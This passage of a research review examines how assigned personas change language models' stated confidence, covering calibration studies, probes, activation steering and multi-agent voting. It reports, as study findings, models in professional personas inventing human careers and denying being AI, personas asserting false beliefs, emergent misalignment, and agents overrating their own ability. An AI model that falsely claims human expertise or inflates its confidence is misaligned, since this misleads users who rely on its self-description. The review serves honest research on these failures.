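| Llama-3-8B | Default | 0.088 | 35.5 | 57.3 | −21.8 | 0.388 |
| | Low conscientiousness | 0.028 | 42.1 | 45.8 | −3.7 | 0.474 |
| | High neuroticism | 0.189 | 24.3 | 37.4 | −13.1 | 0.351 |

HMR can be misleading, as GPT-4o-mini's results show. With the anxious persona, the model was 37.5% confident when right and 55.9% confident when wrong, so a reviewer who checked its low-confidence answers would mostly have checked correct ones. Yet its HMR was higher than in the default condition. This was the worst case. In the other five comparisons for this model, the anxious persona increased the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

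Lower confidence sometimes came with worse answers. Llama-3-70B's agreement with the human labels fell from 0.204 to 0.148 when it played the careless persona, so some of its lower confidence was justified. In Llama-3-8B, the same persona raised HMR from 0.364 to 0.494 on the TREC 2020 collection, while agreement fell from 0.064 to −0.003, no better than chance. The careful persona slightly lowered Llama-3-70B's agreement and raised its confidence in wrong answers by 5 points, but it improved GPT-4o's agreement from 0.306 to 0.325.

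Llama-3-8B was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones even without a personality. Its confidence scores may have reflected how relevant it judged a passage to be, rather than how likely its label was to be correct. About 62% of the passages in LLMJudge are irrelevant, so a model that gives low confidence whenever it labels a passage 0 (irrelevant) would give low confidence to many correct answers. Comparing its confidence at each label would show whether this happened.

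The low-agreeableness persona, which is blunt and sceptical, gave the best labels. It improved agreement with humans in all 24 comparisons, for example from 0.275 to 0.308 for DeepSeek-v3 on LLMJudge with step-by-step instructions. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences makes models give high labels too often and that a sceptical persona counteracts this, but they say the mechanism is an open question. The persona had no consistent effect on confidence. On LLMJudge without step-by-step instructions, it raised GPT-4o's confidence in wrong answers from 82.9% to 86.1% and lowered Llama-3-8B's from 57.3% to 38.0%.

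### A lower level or a better signal

In 21 of the 24 comparisons, the careless persona increased the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A uniform drop in confidence would have left that difference unchanged, so the persona did more than lower confidence overall. But a larger difference in points does not mean that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones more reliably under this persona.

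On TREC 2020, GPT-4o's mean confidence in the default condition was 97.4% on right answers and 88.5% on wrong ones. With the careless persona, the means were 95.3% and 80.0%. If the persona had simply multiplied each default score's distance from 100 by 1.75, the means would have been 95.5% and 79.9%, almost exactly what the study found. That change would keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC would not change. A user could get the same benefit without a persona by raising the confidence threshold below which answers are reviewed.

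The same explanation fits most of the other results. In 16 of the 18 comparisons for the careless persona, excluding Llama-3-8B, the average distance from 100 grew by at least as large a factor on right answers as on wrong ones. In the invariance model, this would be a change in both intercept and slope, with no gain in discrimination. Averages cannot prove this, because individual scores could have changed rank and the persona also changed some of the labels. AUROC would settle the question, but the study does not report it.

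The wording of the instructions also complicates the comparison, because the anxious persona's instruction asks for fears, doubts and self-criticism, and a low confidence score may only show that the model followed it. This doesn't explain every result, since the extraverted persona was told to speak "with enthusiasm and confidence" but made GPT-4o-mini less confident. With the instruction to work in steps, the model's mean confidence on LLMJudge fell from 93.5% to 83.5% on right answers and from 81.0% to 69.8% on wrong ones.

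It is also uncertain how well the prompts produced the intended traits. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the traits that models expressed in dialogue when prompted to have them. Openness and neuroticism came through clearly, but conscientiousness and agreeableness less so. The relevance study's two most consistent results, for low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, thus involve traits that prompts may convey weakly. Because the relevance study used only one wording per persona, it also cannot separate the effect of the trait from that of other features of the instruction, such as its relaxed tone.

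### Combining the personas in a classifier

The researchers also tested whether the eleven conditions together contain more information than the best one alone. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its input for each passage in a fourth collection, TREC 2021, was 22 numbers, the label and the confidence score from every condition. They trained it on the human labels for 10% of the passages, used it to predict the labels for the other 90%, and repeated this 50 times with different samples. The table shows agreement with humans, again as Cohen's kappa.

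| Model | Works in steps | Best single persona | Labels only | Labels and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 0.114 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | Yes | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | No | 0.351 | 0.363 | 0.376 |

Removing the confidence scores lowered agreement in every row, by 0.008 to 0.043, so the scores contained information that the labels did not. A decision tree can use this information even if a score of 80 means different things under different personas, because it can apply a separate cut-off for each persona. It can also learn to rely on Llama-3-8B more when that model's confidence is low. The same scores can still cause errors in software that applies one threshold to every role.

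It is unclear how much the variety of personas contributed. The classifier was trained on about 430 human labels, while the single personas had none, and this alone would help it correct a model that tends to label too generously. Eleven rewordings of the default prompt might have worked just as well, but the study did not make that comparison.

### Thirty-one readers and repeated answers

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the consistency of their answers in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*. Three open models with 14 to 27 billion parameters judged which of two stories was more similar to a third. They answered 200 of these items ten times as each of 31 personas. Eighteen personas were practitioners with a particular method of reading, such as a psychoanalyst or a data scientist, and 13 were lay people.

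The personas differed little in accuracy. Averaged over the models, the tour guide was the most accurate, at 67.7%, and the feminist literary critic the least, at 63.6%. A football player whose prompt said he was "not sure why you got this task" scored 67.0%, slightly above the literary critic's 66.6%.

For each persona, the researchers correlated accuracy with each of the two measures of confidence. The average correlation was 0.42 for answer consistency and 0.07 for stated confidence. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in correctness, and a correlation of 0.07 for about half a percent. Consistency was a statistically significant predictor for all 31 personas, and stated confidence for only 21. These significance results add little, because if the calculation used all 6,000 responses from each persona, even a correlation of 0.03 would have been significant.

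The comparison is less one-sided than it appears from these numbers. In the response template, the model rated its confidence in its analysis of each story from 1 to 10, but not its confidence in its choice of the more similar pair. A model could give high ratings for all three analyses and still have little confidence in that choice, so the low correlation may partly reflect what the model was asked to rate.

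Some of the correlation for consistency may also come from how the measures are defined. If accuracy is the share of the ten runs that were right, a persona that chooses correctly on nine runs has an accuracy and a consistency of 90%. The two measures differ only on items where most runs are wrong. If the more common answer were right on 70% of items regardless of how consistent the runs were, and consistency were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the correlation would still be about 0.21. Another passage in the appendix gives 0.55 instead of 0.42 for what seems to be the same quantity, without explaining the difference, and 0.27 to 0.43 for the individual models. Consistency was probably the better signal, but it is uncertain by how much.

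### Comparing personas by their stated confidence

If stated confidence barely predicts correctness within a persona, a higher average under one persona is weak evidence of better answers. Suppose a psychoanalyst persona averages 9 out of 10 and a retiree persona averages 7. If the psychoanalyst's answers rated 9 are hardly more likely to be right than those rated 7, there is little reason to expect its answers to be better than the retiree's because its average is two points higher. Upravitelev and colleagues do not report average stated confidence for each persona, so the size of such differences in their study is unknown.

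Answer consistency can serve as a check on stated confidence. If an expert prompt raises stated confidence from 6 to 8 but leaves consistency and accuracy unchanged, the persona has probably changed how the model uses the scale. If consistency and accuracy rise too, the higher rating has some support. This check isn't possible with the relevance study's data, which contain only one answer per condition, collected at a temperature of 0, a setting that minimizes random variation between runs.

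Consistency was much less useful for choosing between personas. It ranged only from 80.6% for the fact checker to 83.3% for the tabloid journalist, while across models it ranged from 72.3% for gpt-oss-20b to 91.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Within each model, more consistent personas were not significantly more accurate. Consistency mainly indicated how difficult an item was, since personas tended to get an item wrong when their answers to it varied between runs.

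Disagreement between personas is a similar warning sign, and a majority vote uses it. The vote of all personas and models was right on 75.8% of items, compared with 67.7% for the best single persona. Choosing the best voters afterwards did not help. A selected group of eight reached 82.0% on the items used to choose it but only 70.5% on new ones, almost the same as the full group's 70.25% on those new items.

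Confidence is also harder to grade when the right answer depends on interpretation. Human annotators of this benchmark agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The personas played by Qwen3-14B agreed much more, at 0.73. When practitioner personas other than the two focused on gender mentioned "gender roles", they were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 66.2% when they did not. Upravitelev and colleagues point out that such readings may be valid but missing from the answer key. A persona that is confident in one of them counts as overconfident because it disagrees with the annotators, which is a weaker criticism than that it got a fact wrong.

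### Speaking to a boss or a monarch

Many answers express confidence in ordinary sentences, and a role can change whether a model mentions its uncertainty at all. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions in nine conversational settings. In the neutral setting, the model's only role was to answer accurately. In the others, it played roles such as an employee answering a boss, a suspect answering an interrogator or a citizen answering a monarch. The prompt told the model to choose between a percentage, a hedge or similar phrase, and no expression of confidence.

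In the neutral setting, most models either left out their confidence or expressed it in a single form. When speaking to a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often combined words with numbers, despite instructions to pick one. People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, partly out of politeness. "I believe it may be Vienna, Your Majesty" could therefore reflect courtesy as well as doubt, and a listener cannot tell how much it reflects each.

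To see whether the wording matched correctness, Ulmer and colleagues counted phrases that strengthen a claim and phrases that weaken it. They used Yule's $Y$, which in its standard form is

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthening phrase, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a weakening phrase. If $a = 40$, $b = 10$, $c = 20$ and $d = 20$, $Y$ is 0.33. A value of 1 means the model strengthens only right answers and weakens only wrong ones, and −1 means the reverse.

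This measure and the calibration of the percentages varied widely between settings, even with identical questions. Across these settings and a second test on different school subjects, the calibration error reached 44%, and the use of phrases ranged from perfect to the opposite of what it should be. Some of this variation may come from differences in which answers received a number or a phrase. If a model gives percentages for 30 answers in one setting and 200 in another, the two calibration errors describe different sets of questions. The word lists are also crude, since they include "I believe" and "likely" among the phrases that strengthen a claim.

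The settings varied the speaker's motive as well as the listener's rank. The employee wants to impress the boss, the suspect wants to avoid suspicion, and the scientist at a conference wants to seem rigorous. Any of these motives could affect how certain a model sounds. A cleaner test would keep the motive fixed, change only the listener's rank, and require a percentage in every answer.

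## Whether a persona changes the model's internal estimate or only its report

If an expert persona raises a model's stated confidence from 75% to 90%, it may have changed the model's internal estimate of being right, or only how the model reports that estimate. No published study appears to have tested this by examining a model's internal activity while it states its confidence as an expert and as a novice. Some experiments have examined or altered models' internal confidence without assigning a role. Others assigned roles but measured beliefs, questionnaire answers or claims about being human rather than confidence.

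### What each explanation predicts

An internal estimate here means any quantity inside the model that predicts whether its answer will be right. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | The estimate changes | Only the report changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Signals that predict correctness shift with the persona | These signals stay the same |
| Answers | The model may switch answers, repeat them more or less consistently, or pass less often when mistakes cost points | Answers, consistency and passing stay the same |
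| Ranking by confidence | Can improve or worsen, because the estimate may rise more on some questions than on others | Stays the same, unless different scores merge into one |

Ranking is the weakest of these tests. The ranking stays the same if the internal estimate rises equally on every question, and a change in reporting alone can blur it by pushing many scores to 100. Unchanged answers can mislead too, since a model may become surer of an answer it would have given anyway. Both explanations can also be partly true. Of a 15-point rise in stated confidence, 5 points could come from a higher estimate and 10 from how the model reports it. Separating the two requires some measure of what happens inside the model.

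### Linear probes and activation steering

After each of its layers, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. To build a probe for correctness, researchers record the activations on many questions, note which ones the model gets right, and choose the weights that best predict this. They then test the probe on new questions. If it works, the activations contain information about correctness, although that information may not affect the model's stated confidence.

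The weights also define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. If the directions for accuracy and stated confidence have a cosine of 0.04, a step along the confidence direction changes the accuracy probe's reading only 4% as much as an equal step along the accuracy direction.

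Activation steering tests whether a direction affects the output. While the model is writing, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If stated confidence rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction has a causal effect on the report.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They measured accuracy by having the models attempt each question 50 times. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to rate their chance of solving the question, but not to answer it. All the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so the accuracy probe estimates the model's success rate on a question,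 not whether a finished answer is correct.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and a second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, but this alone is weak evidence that they are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost orthogonal. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy was a stronger test, and it left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power. Removing the directions that best predicted confidence left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. The separation was incomplete, since the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions still had a correlation of up to 0.40.

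Steering along the confidence direction changed the report in all three models. These are the average confidence ratings on MMLU questions, in percent:

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 60.0 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 48.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 66.6 | 77.0 |

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because the unsteered average for Llama on MMLU is 48.5% in one table but 18.7% in another, which tests a steering direction derived only from mathematics problems. Steering directions taken from these base models also worked in the versions trained to follow instructions, moving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from its usual 87.8% down to 11.4% or up to 95.8%.

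A persona could work in the same way, moving activations along the confidence direction without changing the accuracy information. The experiment shows that the report can change in this way, but Miao and Ungar did not assign the models any roles. The closest they came was in the notes they added to the prompt to get a wide range of ratings. One note described the model as "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, and another described it as a capable problem solver. Most of the notes also specified how high or low the rating should be. High and low ratings on the same question therefore came from different notes, so the steering direction may partly encode an instruction to give a high or low number.

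The two directions also became entangled when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. When the directions were calculated instead from differences between average activations, their cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name is questionable because the joint prompt asked for the rating first and the activations preceded any reasoning. Steering confidence in these joint responses also made the solutions less accurate, so a persona that acted along the same direction could make answers less accurate as well as change the reported confidence. Xu and colleagues' AFCE method avoids this by separating the two tasks.

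### Accuracy information that the report leaves out

If a model's activations predict correctness better than its reported confidence does, software could use them to correct the report. Miao and Ungar did this by steering each confidence rating towards the accuracy probe's prediction for that question. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The ECE therefore fell by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper gives a range of 4 to 7. Using the probe's prediction directly as the confidence score would probably have worked about as well, since the steering only makes the model report that prediction.

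Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while probes reached 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and the position in the text. Training could bring some of this information into the report. After Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence that matched how often its own sampled answers were right, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The same training with shuffled confidence figures gave an AUROC of 0.501. The successful version was an exploratory change made after the planned one failed, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

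Probes can also pick up superficial features of a question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, and compared each probe with a classifier that saw only the question's words. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked, but the probe at its best layer always did better. A persona such as "You are a leading expert" also adds words to the prompt, and those words could raise a probe's reading without changing the model's estimate.

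*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* provides the closest evidence for a change in the report alone. Its attitude cues raised stated confidence without bringing it any closer to the model's token probabilities. The two measures were already only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions in a wider comparison of 30 models. However, the cues did not assign a role, and token probabilities are only a rough substitute for an internal estimate of being right.

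### Beliefs under historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied what models given a persona internally represented as true, not how confident they were in their answers. Their 15 main personas were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from particular eras. They ran most experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated some on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

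The central comparison was between false statements the persona would have believed and false statements the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes only what the model says, the model should still represent both statements as false. If it changes the model's beliefs, the model should represent the aether statement more like a true one. The researchers wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona and scored them with a truth probe they had trained on 800 true and 800 false statements.

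The personas were created in four ways. The two lighter methods were a detailed system prompt and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. The two heavier ones were fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character and Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and worldview. The comparison group was models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

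The table shows the results for the three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also presented each false claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

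| Training | Shift towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

Prompted personas, the kind that most products use, changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. The model took on the role, giving the persona's identity in every test, but it defended the persona's false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned models did. Sturgeon and colleagues give an example in which a model fine-tuned as Darwin first asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it withdraws the claim but stays in character, explaining that Darwin is not a physicist.

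Prompting still had a small internal effect. Under every prompted persona, the probe gave higher truth scores to statements the persona would have believed than to similar statements it would have rejected. But prompting did not lower the scores of modern facts that the persona would have denied. This suggests that a prompt does not remove knowledge from the model's internal representations, which is relevant to novice personas.

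The truth probe may partly measure how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Its scores were somewhat related to behaviour, since models defended about 7% of statements with low scores and 27% of those with high ones. Changes in chat formatting also shifted all the scores up or down, so Sturgeon and colleagues compared kinds of statement rather than raw scores. So if an expert persona raised the probe's scores equally on every question, the cause could be either a higher internal estimate or the change in the prompt.

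The study supports the second explanation by analogy. If a model can assert that the aether exists while representing the claim as false, it could also write "90% sure" while its internal estimate stays at 70%. But an expert persona does not require the model to say anything false, and it may improve the internal estimate. A truth probe might also miss a 15-point rise in confidence, which is a much subtler change than a switch from false to true.

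### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The researchers had the models rate all four options for each question, including ones the models would not have chosen. Since only one option can be right, the four confidence scores should total 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

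Putting the answer in the user's message improved calibration. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 26 points when models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", by 18 points when they gave a percentage, and by 10 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true". The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" refers to the first of these. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2, where ECE fell by 8 to 11 points. It also appeared, though it was usually weaker, on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options.

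This shows that a model's confidence in a fixed answer can change a lot without any new evidence about the question. The change may not be limited to the report, because the model may evaluate an answer differently when it appears to be its own. The probability of the word "true" was also 16 points higher on average for the model's own answers, and that measure doesn't depend on the model writing a number. The prompts also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

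The result did not involve personas, but it suggests a way they could affect confidence. "You are a physics expert" describes the supposed author of the answer. If that description makes the model more confident in its own answers, the expert persona should have less effect when the same answer is attributed to a user. If the persona instead makes the model use higher numbers in general, it should raise the ratings equally in both cases. Comparing expert and novice personas on the model's own answers and on user-attributed answers would distinguish these possibilities.

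### Self-reports and behaviour under personas

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models behaved as they said they would, and collected confidence ratings under assigned personas in one of its four tasks. The models answered factual questions and rated their confidence, then reviewed their answers and rated their confidence again. Separately, they answered a questionnaire about their attitude to one of two policies, either reporting well-calibrated confidence or keeping their confidence stable. The researchers correlated a model's attitude to a policy with how closely its ratings followed that policy.

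The first test varied the sampling settings and the wording of the system prompt, with no persona. The correlation between questionnaire answers and task behavior was 0.67 when both were in the same conversation and 0.53 when they were in separate ones. With 30 different personas, the correlation across separate conversations was only 0.38, even though the personas generally made the questionnaire answers more consistent from one conversation to the next. On a task that measured whether models gave in to social pressure, separating the conversations reduced the correlation from 0.47 to about zero, and personas raised it only to 0.09.

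A model given a persona can describe its attitude to confidence consistently without its confidence ratings following that description more closely. A "cautious analyst" that says it is careful with uncertainty may therefore not give cautious ratings. But the fall in correlation from 0.53 to 0.38 is modest and may have other causes. The comparison without personas varied different features of the prompt, and a correlation depends on how much the things being compared vary. A general tendency to agree, like the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in 56 models, could also affect the questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues could check for this in most tasks by comparing answers about opposite policies, but not for confidence, because the two confidence policies were not true opposites.

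The study also cannot separate the model's internal estimate from its report, because both the questionnaire answers and the confidence ratings are text the model writes. It gives correlations but not each persona's average confidence, calibration or AUROC, so it does not show whether one persona was more confident than another or whether any difference was justified.

### Claims of professional experience

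Professional personas often lead models to make false claims about why they should be trusted. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired it. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of responses without a professional persona, but in only 36.2% when assigned the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, classical musician or small business owner.

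On the first question, models acknowledged being an AI in 35.4% of responses as the financial advisor but in only 3.8% as the neurosurgeon. In one example, a model in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. The prompt had supplied the 25 years of experience, so the model was partly following instructions. Responses that did not mention AI did not necessarily contain an invented biography, and the study did not count how many did.

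Diep then tried small changes to the neurosurgeon prompt in a separate run:

| Instruction | Responses that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Always prioritize honesty | 26.2% |
| Answer honestly if asked about your true nature | 66.6% |

The models could therefore often describe themselves accurately while keeping the role, but a general request for honesty was not enough. The effect of the last instruction varied widely, and it reduced disclosure in at least one model.

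Diep did not measure confidence in answers, but a statement such as "I am 95% sure" is also a statement about the speaker. If a model invents a surgeon's career to fit its role, it may also state the confidence expected of a surgeon. The results suggest telling the model to report the chance that its own answer is correct, even if the character would feel more or less certain. It is untested whether this works as well for confidence as it did for AI disclosure. Cautious wording is not a sufficient safeguard, because the supposed surgeon in the example conversation acknowledged uncertainty while still claiming years of experience that the model does not have.

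### A direct test of the two explanations

Of the relevant studies, only Kocielnik et al. measured confidence in answers under assigned personas, and they did not examine the models' internal activity. Miao and Ungar measured confidence without role personas, as did Sanz-Guerrero et al. Both Diep and Sturgeon et al. assigned personas but did not measure confidence. Their results apply to expert and novice confidence scores only by inference.

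A direct test would have an open-weight model answer the same questions as an expert, as a novice and with no persona. Researchers would train a correctness probe on the answers without a persona, then check that it still separates right answers from wrong ones under each role. They would also need a neutral persona with a prompt of similar length, to measure how much the added text alone shifts the probe. With invented figures, the average results might look like this:

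| Condition | Probe's estimate | Stated confidence | Questions passed when mistakes cost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| Neutral persona | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| Expert, only the report changes | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Expert, the estimate changes | 84% | 90% | 15% |

In the third row, the expert persona raises stated confidence by 15 points, but the probe's estimate and the model's willingness to answer stay the same. In the fourth row, all three change together. Grading the answers would show whether the higher estimate is justified. If accuracy stays at 70%, the persona has made the model's internal estimate too high, not just its stated confidence.

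Researchers could then use steering to test the cause, by measuring how far the expert persona moves the activations along the confidence direction and subtracting that movement while the model rates a fixed answer. If stated confidence falls back to 75% and the probe's estimate stays at 70%, the persona was acting mainly on the report. If stated confidence remains near 90%, the persona must also be working in some other way. For commercial models whose activations are unavailable, researchers can compare only the stated confidence, the answers and the choice to pass, and a model playing an expert might pass less often simply because the role calls for boldness.

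## Specialists, managers and interns in groups of agents

In a multi-agent system, other agents may act on a model's confidence score. Typically, a developer gives each agent a role, the agents answer a question and rate their confidence, and a vote or a lead agent decides the final answer. A role can change both the score an agent gives itself and how much weight the others give its answer.

### Specialist roles and initial confidence

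A developer can make an agent a specialist by telling it that it is a chemist, or by using a model with extra training in chemistry. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, tested both approaches with models of eight billion parameters from the Llama 3 family. The agents judged 20 statements about which drugs treat which conditions, half of them true, as "correct", "incorrect" or "neither". The researchers used the token probability of the chosen option as the agent's confidence, so the agents never stated a figure. These are the results before any agent saw another's answer:

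| Agents | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, one shared role | 70% | 81% | +11 | 22 |
| General model, random roles | 64% | 83% | +19 | 19 |
| General and specialist models, random roles | 60% | 72% | +12 | 12 |
| General and specialist models, matching roles | 60% | 72% | +12 | 16 |

Random roles made the general model slightly more confident and less accurate, which widened the gap between its confidence and accuracy from 11 points to 19. The ECE fell, but its value for the shared role comes from only 20 answers spread over ten bins, so chance probably inflates it. The six-point loss of accuracy is also uncertain, because it amounts to about one more mistake per role on 20 statements.

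Extra training had a clearer effect on confidence than role labels did. Adding the specialist models lowered average confidence by 11 points and accuracy by 4. Giving each specialist the role that matched its training changed neither average. The difference in ECE may only reflect that there were many more combinations with random roles.

A model's assigned role was also a poor predictor of its accuracy. The medical model, in the role of a clinical physician, got 70% of the statements right, no more than the general model. A multilingual model in the role of a "language mediator" got 85% right, and a cybersecurity model got 80%. These figures don't rank the models' medical knowledge, because the researchers chose statements on which the medical model and the others tended to disagree.

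However, the multilingual model was less confident than the cybersecurity model. It gave the right option an average probability of 0.55, compared with 0.78 for the cybersecurity model. Its confidence in its correct answers therefore averaged at most about 65%, while the cybersecurity model's averaged at least 84%. When the two disagreed, a vote weighted by confidence would usually favour the cybersecurity model, even though that model made one more mistake.

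### Votes weighted by confidence

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes ReConcile, a voting method that uses agents' confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score. The system combines the scores of agents that gave the same answer and selects the answer with the highest combined score. The rounds continue until all the agents agree.

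One simple way to combine scores is to add them up, with an optional weight for each role:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i\, c_i$$

Here $S(a)$ is the total for answer $a$, $a_i$ is the answer of agent $i$, $c_i$ is its stated confidence and $r_i$ is the weight for its role. If the role also affects $c_i$, the system counts the role twice.

Suppose an agent with an expert persona votes for A and two agents with novice personas vote for B. Each would state 70% confidence without a persona, but the expert now states 90% and each novice 55%. The developer may also multiply the expert's vote by 1.5.

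| What the role affects | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 140 | B |
| Only the weight | 105 | 140 | B |
| Only the stated confidence | 90 | 110 | B |
| Both | 135 | 110 | A |

The developer wanted the expert's vote to count 1.5 times as much as a novice's. When the role also affects confidence, the expert's vote counts about 2.5 times as much and outweighs both novices' votes combined. That extra weight is justified only if the expert prompt made the answer more accurate, and expert prompts rarely change accuracy much.

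The rule for combining scores also affects which answer wins. According to Kaesberg, ReConcile averages the scores for each answer. With a plain average, an answer backed by one expert at 90% would beat an answer backed by any number of novices at 55%, because adding more novices at 55% does not raise their average.

Treating the scores as true probabilities can distort the vote even more. When independent agents choose between two options, the best weight for each vote is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of being right. If stated confidence is used as $p$, an expert at 90% gets a weight of 2.20 and a novice at 55% gets 0.20, so one expert outweighs ten novices. If all of them are actually right 60% of the time, as in the first worked example, every vote should have a weight of 0.41.

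A lead agent can make the same mistake without using a formula. If it reads "physics expert, 90% sure", it may treat the title and the number as two reasons to believe the answer. But if the model stated 90% only because it was assigned the title, the number adds no evidence.

It is unclear how much it helps in practice to weight votes by confidence. Kaesberg notes that ReConcile clearly outperformed its baseline but also used a different model for each agent, which gave the group a broader range of knowledge. So the improvement can't be credited to the weighting alone. In Kaesberg's own experiments with Llama 3 models, changing the information agents had when they voted made little difference to performance.

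### Choosing a reviewer by self-rated ability

Some systems use agents' self-ratings to decide which agent does the work. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that had to review a contract within 12 hours. Agents in legal, commercial and general roles rated their own ability to do the review, and a lead agent chose one of them. The contract's most important fault was a clause about where data could be processed, and only the legal agent could look up the company policy needed to recognize it.

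In 240 runs with ten models, the lead agent did not choose the legal agent 149 times (62%). The general analyst received 57% of the reviews and caught the fault in 35% of them. The legal agent received 38% of the reviews and caught the fault in 84% of them.

To measure overclaiming, the researchers converted self-ratings of low, medium and high to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, then subtracted the score the same model achieved in the same role when it reviewed the contract alone. On average, the commercial agent overrated itself by 0.148, while the general analyst's rating almost exactly matched its score. The score covered three faults of differing difficulty, so an analyst could rate itself accurately overall and still be a poor choice for the fault that mattered most.

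The general analyst therefore got most of the work more because of speed than because it exaggerated its ability. The prompts led the legal agent to mention a backlog and estimate several days for the review, and encouraged the general analyst to act quickly. When the researchers removed the lead agent's deadline, the share of contracts that went to the wrong reviewer fell from 77% to 20%. Better calibrated self-ratings would not have solved this problem, because the lead agent also considered how quickly each reviewer could finish.

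### Reports from a vice president and an intern

In another simulation, Ma and colleagues tested whether a reporter's rank affects how carefully others check a claim. A reviewing agent received a report that blamed an outside vendor for a 47-minute outage. The real cause was an internal change that cut available database connections from 200 to 20.

The report always reached the same wrong conclusion, but it came from a vice president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent without a title. Ten models each played four kinds of reviewer, with three runs for each combination of model, reviewer and source, or 480 runs in total. The reviewer gave a private opinion, could then open up to two records, gave its opinion again and published a finding.

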